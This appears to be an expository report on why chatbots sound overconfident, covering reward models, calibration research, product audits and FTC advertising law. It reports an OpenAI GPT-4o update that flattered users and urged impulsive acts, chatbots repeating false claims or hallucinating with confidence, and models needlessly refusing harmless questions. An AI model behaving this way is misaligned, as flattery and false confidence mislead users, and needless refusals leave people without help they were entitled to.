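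Instructions can also change how cautiously a model answers. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, found that an open model from OpenAI made fewer confident errors when praised for caution and gave riskier answers when praised for competence. A company can therefore adjust its chatbot's caution to some extent by changing the chatbot's standing instructions, without retraining the model.

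### From ratings to a manner

Human ratings affect tone more directly, through the reward model that developers build from raters' choices between pairs of answers. The model scores each answer, and the usual formula predicts that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^−*g*), where *g* is the gap between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 2 points predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time.

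This process can produce a confident tone even if raters never ask for one. If hedged answers lose slightly more often than they win, the reward model learns to score hedges lower. The language model is trained to raise its score, not to reproduce the raters' mix of choices, so a slight dislike of hedges can remove them from most answers, including those where raters would have accepted them.

Zhou and colleagues found signs of both steps in 2024. They examined four datasets of compared answers, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, that were used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The raters apparently disliked hedging a little but had no particular preference for expressions of certainty.

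The reward model favored plain answers over hedged ones much more strongly than raters in the collections did. It gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If the usual formula applies, the gap between plain and hedged answers implies that a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the collections, hedged texts won only 9% less often than plain ones. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because Zhou and colleagues scored only the opening words of replies, such as "I think it's", which look unlike the complete answers in the training data. Raters in the collections may also have rejected some hedged answers because they were vague or wrong, not because they were hedged.

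Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence by keeping the answer the same. They made two copies of answers from a standard test of reward models, then added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score above the other, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the answer. When the researchers gave the better answer a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one, the reward models rated the worse answer higher far more often than before.

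Leng and colleagues compared two small open models before and after preference training. Both models rated their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The ratings were spread out before the training and bunched near the top afterwards. This agrees with the shift from hedges to expressions of certainty that Zhou and colleagues saw in older models, but it is only a partial replication, because the prompt requested a numerical rating and chatbot users seldom ask for one.

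In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) draws the much stronger conclusion that training on human ratings makes models structurally indifferent to truth. The essay contains no new measurements, and a difference of half a percentage point in the frequency of hedges can't support so broad a claim. Developers also use other rewards. OpenAI says it rewards correctness, as well as safety and whether users like the answer.

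### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Developers usually pay raters to compare answers. Chatbot users can also rate answers by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and in April 2025 OpenAI gave those clicks a larger role in training. The company explained what followed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. As well as flattering people, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

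OpenAI had only weak warning signs before launch. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no launch test for it. It therefore had to choose between favourable figures and the unease of a few testers, and it chose the figures. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

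OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change would help only with faults that users eventually notice.

This is unusually direct evidence for one part of the commercial explanation. OpenAI used customers' reactions to train ChatGPT, and those reactions changed its manner for the worse and then helped persuade the company to release the update. But the evidence is about flattery. OpenAI doesn't report that the update made ChatGPT express more certainty about facts, and it described its account of the causes as an early assessment. The company also reversed the release within days, so commercial feedback doesn't always determine which version a company keeps.

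OpenAI wrote that it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track overall progress than to block a launch. It then committed to treating both problems as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when trials with users look good.

### Stated and internal confidence

If training changes how a model writes more than what it knows, the confidence it expresses should diverge from the confidence implied by its internal probabilities. As DeVilling points out, even a model with perfectly calibrated internal confidence misleads users if it always writes "The answer is X."

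OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Training can therefore damage a model's internal confidence as well as the wording of its answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's two charts as evidence that pretraining produces calibrated models and that later training can undo this.

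The certainty that models expressed in words was also a weak guide to their accuracy. In the second half of 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice exam questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models, using prompts that asked for reasoning or some expression of certainty. On average, 20% of the replies expressed certainty and 14% contained hedges. The confident replies were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

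In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families to answer questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed options, they compared this rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Praise or criticism at the start of the prompt raised the ratings without bringing them closer to the probabilities.

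Zhang and colleagues also compared pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions. The calibration error of the stated ratings averaged 19.1 percentage points for the pretrained models and 28.7 for the instruction-trained versions. In the instruction-trained versions, both the ratings and the internal probabilities clustered near the top of the scale, so neither varied much. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers gave the pretrained models two worked examples and the others an instruction. It also doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings, since training to follow instructions has several parts.

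Newer commercial models have done much better in at least one test. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash trivia questions and had them state their confidence with each answer. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 94% of the time for Sonnet and 96% for DeepSeek. The calibration error was about 5 percentage points for Sonnet and 3 for DeepSeek.

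These results are encouraging but fragile. The test used only 99 fairly easy questions, on which Sonnet made eight errors and DeepSeek nine. Rewording the request for a confidence score moved 4 to 9% of the scores across an 80% threshold, even though the answers were unchanged. Results for longer texts also looked less reassuring. In short biographies by DeepSeek, the average stated confidence was 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and still 83% for the five that it contradicted.

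Meyer and colleagues also found that the answer key had marked seven correct answers as wrong, a problem that could affect many earlier studies. For example, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, when the model's answer of eight was right. A correct answer marked wrong looks like a confident error, so mistakes in a benchmark can make a good model seem overconfident. The effect is largest when the model makes few real errors.

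The gap between the two 2026 studies probably has several causes. Zhang and colleagues included many older and smaller models and harder tasks. They also mainly tested whether two measures of confidence agree, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared stated confidence with the truth. At the least, the newer study shows that commercial training doesn't always destroy a model's ability to report doubt. But the researchers in both studies had to ask for a number, and a model that can give a sensible number on request may still show no doubt in its ordinary answers.

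### Training for calibration

Developers can also reward honest confidence directly. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of doing so. In the first, they retrained the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on answers that people had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected. In the second, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores. They compared each answer's score with a running average and added

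2 × (score − average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

so an answer that scores 1 point above the average gains 0.8 points if the model states 90% confidence, and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For an answer 1 point below the average, the signs are reversed.

Both methods lowered calibration error in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and accuracy either improved or stayed about the same as under ordinary training. In the best-documented case, on school mathematics problems, the first method cut a Llama model's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. The methods are cheap because they need no answer key, but they use raters' approval as a stand-in for truth. If raters like a fluent falsehood, this training will teach the model to state it with more confidence.

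Mehul Damani and colleagues used an answer key instead in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their model states a confidence *c* with each answer. It earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the square of the difference between *c* and that 1 or 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.09 points if it states 30%, and −0.4 if it states 100%. The model earns the most by stating its true probability of being right, *p*, which earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

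This differs from the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, which lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. On an ordinary exam, a model that abstains loses the points it would have earned from correct guesses, while one that answers and adds "I'm about 30% sure" keeps them. Stating confidence honestly reduces accuracy only slightly in these studies, so technical limits explain some of the overconfidence, but less than they might seem to. Damani's method needs questions with known answers, so it suits mathematics and trivia better than advice about a lease, and good results in small models don't guarantee the same in the largest ones. A developer would also have to turn the numbers into wording that users understand and don't resent.

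### Research habits and sales

Right-or-wrong grading came from human exams, not from efforts to sell chatbots. Researchers adopted it because it is cheap and makes results easy to compare, and both universities and companies report those results. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* included six of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. A university group that develops a cautious model gets the same lower score as a company would, and may find its work harder to publish.

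Preference training also affects the confidence of models from outside the commercial market. Leng and colleagues saw confidence cluster near the top of the scale in two pairs of models, one of which was Tulu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that doesn't sell chatbot subscriptions. A developer can therefore produce an overconfident model without a commercial motive, just by using the standard methods and data.

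Companies also use the scores to market their models. Google's technical summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on several of these benchmarks, OpenAI has published results on most of them, and both companies present such figures to customers in launch announcements. A lower score can therefore reduce a company's sales as well as its prestige. The treatment of SimpleQA suggests that the choice of which figure to report matters as much as the design of the test. OpenAI researchers built it to count wrong answers and abstentions separately, but Kalai and colleagues note that people often report only its accuracy figure, contrary to the designers' intentions. OpenAI's guidelines for its models also rank an admission of uncertainty above a confident error, so a developer that follows them may rank lower on leaderboards.

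A company can't easily escape accuracy-only scoring alone. If it trains its model to abstain when unsure while its rivals' models guess, buyers who look only at accuracy will see a weaker product. Competition didn't create this scoring convention, but it reinforces it. A shared change in scoring would remove much of the penalty for caution, even if companies cared just as much about sales.

Customer feedback is a more purely commercial influence than paid ratings, because thumbs-up clicks come from the customers a company wants to keep. Paid raters may dislike hedges for reasons unrelated to revenue. OpenAI didn't disclose how much weight it gave thumbs-up clicks in the GPT-4o update, so outsiders can't compare their effect with that of paid ratings or exam scores.

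## Tests of products on sale

Developers can train a model to guess less, and outside tests of finished products are the best way to see whether they have. The testers include a benchmarking company, a seller of data about misinformation, a group of public broadcasters and several teams of academics. They choose very different questions, and some stand to gain from the results.

### Knowledge tests in late 2026

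AA-Omniscience tests factual recall, adding a point for a right answer, subtracting one for a wrong answer and leaving the score unchanged when a model abstains. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics and doesn't let models search the web. The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not right. A rate of 50% means that when a model didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers were false.

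In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranking, from about the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The shares in the table are calculated from the published scores and rounded.

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
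| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Claude answered more questions correctly, but when it lacked the answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini. Leaving partial answers aside, about 93% of Gemini's answers were right, compared with about 76% of Claude's. Someone using the two models as oracles on questions this hard would be safer with Gemini, even though it answered fewer correctly. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which leads on accuracy, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

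Models have improved a great deal in a year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that in November 2025 only four of 40 models scored above zero on the original version of the test, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led an early 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis with 33, and GPT-6 Astra led a later one with 44. The highest accuracy rose from 57% to 67% between those two rankings. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week in September 2026, Artificial Analysis measured an 8-point gain in accuracy and a drop in the hallucination rate from 60% to 54%.

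Guessing fell even faster in Google's models. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%. Its successor's rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and it still ranked first for overall ability. Any pressure on Google to sell confident answers didn't prevent this drop.

These error rates are much higher than users would see in everyday use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models could already answer and gives the models no search tool. A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the original version, 1%, presumably because it declined almost every question. Artificial Analysis has a commercial interest in the industry, since it sells research and private benchmarking and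 its potential customers include AI developers.

The overall ranking from Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives developers a reason to train models to abstain, unlike most of the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025. Under the weights adopted in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. A model that answered 60% of the questions correctly and abstained on the rest would score 11 of those 15 points. If it guessed on the rest and got a quarter of them right, it would score 7. Another 10% of the ranking comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions on which guessing can still raise a model's score. Each model is asked to state its confidence, but the published score counts only right answers.

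### Seven chatbots on how to vote

Voting rules are a more realistic test, because people ask about them and election offices publish the answers. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), although few voters knowingly consult them about elections.

The largest recent test is Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The nonprofit hired a consultancy, Dewey Digital, which entered popular searches from Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word into seven AI products. By late October it had 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Some of those errors were harmless, but 5.9% of the answers could have led someone to miss a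 deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across questions of all kinds, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

Error rates varied more by product than by question. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. McQue reported that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Anthropic advertises Claude more modestly than OpenAI advertises ChatGPT, so at least in this test, how boldly a company marketed its product did not predict how often the product was wrong.

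The products still refused, failed or gave no answer on 14% of a set of voting questions in English and on 32% of the same questions in Spanish. Spanish speakers are therefore more likely to get no answer, which is unhelpful but may be better than a wrong polling date.

Innovating for the Public Good published totals for the whole project but not the size of the October sample, so small differences between products may mean little. It also chose to test attacks aimed at Democratic candidates, which matters for its findings on candidates but hardly for those on deadlines.

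Other tests have produced very different results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots. The gap between 5% and 36% is too wide to be chance. It probably comes from harder questions and stricter grading, and is a good reason not to quote any one figure as the error rate of chatbots.

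Comparisons with earlier years have the same problem, though accuracy seems to have improved. In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five models and judged about half the answers inaccurate (AI Democracy Projects, *Seeking Reliable Election Information*, 2024). None of the models correctly said that Texas bars voters from wearing campaign hats at the polls. Those models answered from their training data, whereas today's products can look things up. To make ChatGPT's answers more accurate before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI also connected it to data that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials (OpenAI, *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026).

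### News audits and the end of "I can't answer that"

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, publishes the best-known figures on refusals. It regularly picks ten false claims circulating online and asks leading chatbots about each in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone who wants help spreading it. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other two rows.

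| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

The headline is accurate, but it omits that good answers also became more common. The chatbots stopped declining to answer, and slightly more than half of the questions they used to decline now led to repeated falsehoods. NewsGuard (2025) counted a non-response as a failure in its June 2025 report, and by that measure the failure rate fell over the year from 49% to 35%. If a refusal does neither good nor harm, users gained only if a debunking does more than about 1.2 times as much good as a repeated falsehood does harm.

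Each NewsGuard audit is small, with 30 prompts to each of ten chatbots, or 300 answers in all. A third of the prompts imitate someone trying to produce propaganda, and NewsGuard picks claims that are spreading fast, when reliable reports may still be scarce. The figures are useful for following a trend, but they greatly overstate how often an ordinary question about the news gets a false answer. NewsGuard also sells its database of false claims to AI companies, so it benefits when people worry about the problem.

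The increase seems to have partly reversed. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time in January 2026. The claims were different from those tested earlier, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

Chatbots look better when compared with search engines. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters working with NewsGuard counted a chatbot as failing if it didn't challenge a false narrative at all, and a search engine as failing if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often. Shah and Bender's defence of the list of links lacked this kind of evidence, and some of it now goes against them, at least for propaganda.

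In the largest study of chatbots and news, published in October 2025, journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers they assessed. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised the study with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the journalists put a common set of 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. Bad sourcing was the most common fault, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated facts. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

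The assistants refused only 0.5% of the questions, down from 3% in a smaller BBC test about half a year earlier. In the guide that accompanies the study, the EBU and BBC count refusing to answer legitimate news questions as a fault, along with an over-confident tone. They wanted assistants to answer the questions they could and admit when they couldn't answer.

The products in that study are now about 18 months old, and the broadcasters have a stake in the result. The EBU and BBC used the report to argue that publishers need more control over how AI assistants use their content, and EBU (2025) announced that members were pressing European and national regulators to enforce existing laws. A broadcaster may also be quicker than a reader to call a missing credit "significant". This objection applies less to the 20% figure for accuracy than to the 45% figure.

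### The disappearing medical disclaimer

Medical disclaimers are easier to count than errors because they use familiar phrases. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sonali Sharma and colleagues gave 500 medical questions, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions to several generations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They searched the replies for disclaimers. The share of answers to medical questions that contained one fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For the images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

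The study counted a reply only if it acknowledged that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice, so "you should see a doctor about this" was not enough. A model that replaced a stock disclaimer with good advice about when to seek help would look worse in this study, although its users might be better off. The 2022 figure also comes from the few models that existed then. But a fall from one answer in four to one in a hundred is too large for either limitation to explain.

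Some companies dropped the warnings faster than others. Google's models gave the most warnings and DeepSeek's gave none. Oddly, models included warnings more often when people asked about mental health or managing symptoms than when they asked about emergencies or drug interactions, where a mistake could be fatal.

Sharma and colleagues recommend that companies require disclaimers in all medical output and adapt them to the severity of the case. They did not test whether the old disclaimers had protected anyone. Those disclaimers appeared in a quarter of answers, with little regard for risk, so they may not have helped much.

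### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Lawyers have a professional duty to check their sources, and they pay for tools that promise to make this easier. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters told customers that it avoided hallucinations by relying on content from its legal database, Westlaw. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024).

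Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 legal questions and fixed the test plan in advance. Some were ordinary research questions, and some depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law. Others contained a false premise, such as asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case, when she had joined the majority. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or the facts, or if it cited a source that did not support it.

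Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, which had no legal database, on 43%. Searching real documents reduced hallucinations but didn't come close to eliminating them. Lexis+ AI gave accurate and complete answers to 65% of the questions and Westlaw's tool to 42%. Another Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers more than 60% of the time.

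Much of the dispute was about the definition of "hallucination", as it was when Texas's attorney general challenged a hospital software company's claimed hallucination rate. LexisNexis could defend its "hallucination-free" slogan if it meant only that the linked cases exist, even when a case decides the opposite of what the tool wrote. A lawyer in a hurry would probably take it to mean more than that. Thomson Reuters replied that about 90% of answers were accurate in its own tests, which were based on how customers used the product. That may also be right, since the academics deliberately included questions likely to cause errors. Customers could inspect the academics' questions but not the company's tests.

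These products date from early 2024. Both companies have since replaced them, and later tests cover other tools. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published scores for three specialist legal products and ChatGPT on about 200 research questions. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, ahead of a group of lawyers at 69%. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. Participation was voluntary, so the test covered companies that expected to do well, as the theory of voluntary disclosure predicts.

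A newer benchmark penalizes hallucination more heavily than either of these. Artificial Analysis and Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, check every document that a model produces against the source files in 120 legal tasks. Work that meets every other requirement but contains one material hallucination gets no credit, which is close to how a judge would treat it. However, the benchmark tests models rather than the research products that law firms subscribe to, so testing the slogans of 2024 against the current versions of those products would require rerunning Magesh's questions on them.

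### What patients get from a model that knows the answer

A model capable of giving the right answer can still fail to help the person asking. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford showed this with a randomised trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who develops a sudden, terrible headache on a night out, and agreed on which conditions were relevant and how urgently each person needed care. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong and what to do, on a scale from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3 and a third used Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

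| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. They often left out necessary details, as patients do with doctors. The models' responses included a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations, but they also included wrong ones, and people couldn't tell which to believe. Small differences in wording also had large effects. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

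The three models came out in the spring of 2024, more than two and a half years ago, so the result may not hold for current models. Today's models know more medicine, and the better ones may ask for missing details. But the models tested alone already named the condition correctly about 95% of the time, so lack of medical knowledge was not what held people back on that task. More medical knowledge would leave most of the gap in place unless models also became better at getting information from people and making their main point clear. Only another trial with current models could show whether they have.

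Companies mostly use cheaper tests. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, has a model reply to 5,000 written health conversations and grades the replies against doctors' criteria. No patient has to understand the replies or act on them. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patients in their study, the simulated patients did much better than the human participants. Although a high score on such a test is good evidence that the model can write a sound reply, it is weak evidence that someone at home with chest pain will do the right thing.

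An advertisement claiming expert-level medical knowledge would have been fairly accurate for the models in the trial working alone, if measured by their ability to name a condition. But the people using them got almost none of the benefit. These participants were sober adults reading about an invented illness, with no fear or pain of their own, so they could have been more careful than real patients or less motivated.

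### Why refusals and warnings fell

The commercial explanation of these trends is that refusals and disclaimers annoy customers and remind them to doubt the product. When *MIT Technology Review* reported Sharma and colleagues' findings in 2025, OpenAI declined to say whether it had intentionally reduced the number of disclaimers. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, suggested to the magazine that removing them could be a way to win users' trust. This motive is plausible, but nobody has produced a document in which a company states it.

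Web search explains much of the fall in refusals. A 2024 chatbot with no access to the news had to decline questions about last week's events, while one that can search usually finds something. NewsGuard describes the change as a tradeoff that came with search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that AI companies also updated their chatbots to decline fewer prompts. After NewsGuard's 2025 audit, however, Google released models that guess far less often on AA-Omniscience, which it would not have done if it simply wanted its models never to admit ignorance.

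Search has little to do with the disclaimers, though, since access to a search engine doesn't make a model a doctor. Disclaimers might have become less common because models improved. Sharma and colleagues found that models which read mammograms more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, which is consistent with warnings fading as they become less necessary. But the differences between types of question don't fit this explanation, because if models or their makers were matching warnings to risk, answers about drug interactions would be among the last to lose them.

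Users rightly complained about needless refusals. Paul Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest (2023) from harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and advertised the new ones as less likely to do so. These models mostly refused for safety reasons, not because they didn't know the answer. But a company that trains a model to stop refusing harmless questions may also unintentionally train it to stop admitting what it doesn't know. The influence of complaints is hard to separate from commercial pressure, because companies listen to complaints partly to keep their customers.

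Some of the explanations would be easy to tell apart with the right data. Running one model on the same news questions with search on and off would show how many refusals search removes. If companies dropped warnings because accuracy improved, the warnings should last longest on the kinds of question that models still get wrong, and anyone with access to old and new versions could check this. It is harder to tell whether companies wanted to please customers or to be useful. That would require the companies' own records, showing whether they compared versions with and without disclaimers, and whether they chose based on how many users came back or how many made a worse medical decision.

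Nonprofit models such as Tulu 2 would also make a good comparison. If their disclaimers disappeared at the same rate, the change would not need a commercial explanation. Sharma and colleagues studied only companies that compete for users, so their figures can't show whether the change needs one.

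## Law on advertised abilities

American regulators can act against a misleading advertisement without proving a motive, which matters because outsiders can only guess why companies dropped refusals and disclaimers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, looks at what an advertisement is likely to make customers believe, so a company can break the law by advertising its chatbot as an expert even if it sincerely thinks the claim is true.

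### Deception, evidence and puffery

The FTC (1983) described its test for deception in a letter to Congress. A company's statement, act or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to show that the advertisement fooled anyone.

If reasonable people could read an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Sellers are not liable for outlandish misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The standard also depends on the audience. The FTC judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and an advertisement for a cure aimed at dying patients by how the advertisement affects such patients.

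The FTC considers the whole advertisement, but a true sentence in small print doesn't necessarily correct a false headline, because many reasonable people read only the headline. Correcting the impression later, for instance on a label, may not help either. The notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" reaches people after they have opened the product, so it would be a weak defence for an advertisement that had already misled them. Advertisers don't have to disclose everything customers would find useful, though. Leaving out a fact is deceptive only if the rest of the advertisement would mislead people without it.

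An advertiser must have evidence for an objective claim before making it. This evidence is called substantiation. The FTC (1984) reasons that such a claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. An advertiser without one breaks the law even if the claim later proves true, although the FTC may then choose not to pursue the case. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the cost of testing, the harm a false claim could do and what experts consider adequate. A company that advertises a particular level of proof, as in "tests prove", must have at least that much.

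Puffery is exaggeration or opinion that the law assumes no reasonable buyer takes as fact. *On Puffery* (Tushnet, 2019) quotes a federal appeals court that recognised at least two kinds: boasts too exaggerated for a reasonable buyer to rely on, and claims of superiority too vague to be more than opinion. But when a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC decided the phrase was not puffery, because it made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable.

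The FTC hesitates to bring cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because their sellers need repeat customers and have little to gain from lying. Chatbots are cheap and people use them often, but many of their answers are credence goods, whose quality users can't easily judge even after using them. This reason for restraint therefore applies only weakly to chatbots.

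### Three sample claims

A seller that advertises a product as "98% accurate" has made an objective claim and must already have tests that support it. The tests must match the way people use the product, so a math score couldn't support an advertisement about tax advice. The seller couldn't defend the claim as puffery, and the FTC would presume the claim was material because it was explicit.

"PhD-level expert" is harder to classify. A company could argue that the phrase is puffery, since "level" has no agreed meaning. The FTC could reply that customers take it as a real comparison with human experts, especially when the launch page puts exam scores beside it. OpenAI's published results for GPT-5 would probably support a claim that the model does as well as specialists on some difficult tests, but not a promise that a question about a lease will get an expert's answer. The FTC might need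 a survey to show that reasonable customers understand the phrase as that promise.

"Your helpful assistant" is almost certainly legally safe, because "helpful" is an opinion and "assistant" describes a role without setting a standard of work. It would be riskier in an advertisement that showed a worried parent asking about a child's dose of medicine, because the pictures could imply that the answer is reliable.

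### Cases over AI claims

The table lists seven settlements with the FTC, the Texas attorney general or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors. Because the companies settled, no trial established whether the allegations were true.

| Company | Regulator | Claim | Main allegation | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | FTC | "The world's first robot lawyer" | No test against a human lawyer | $193,000 |
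| Workado | FTC | 98% accuracy in detecting AI text | About 53% on non-academic text | None |
| Air AI | FTC | AI that replaces service staff and earns buyers large sums | False claims about earnings, refunds and performance | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment |
| Pieces Technologies | Texas | Under 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 | Rate "likely inaccurate" | None |
| Delphia | SEC | AI that used clients' data to pick investments | No such ability | $225,000 |
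| Global Predictions | SEC | "Expert AI-driven forecasts" | False claims about its use of AI | $175,000 |
| Presto Automation | SEC | AI that removed the need for staff to take orders | People stepped in on most orders | None |

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service that drafted legal letters and court forms. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the company promised that customers could sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website displayed praise that seemed to come from the *Los Angeles Times*, but a high-school student had written it for the newspaper's youth site. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase about the incident and got a half-page demand letter. The company had not tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check its quality. In January 2022 its chief executive promised the State Bar of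 California that it would stop using the "robot lawyer" claim, but the company kept using it.

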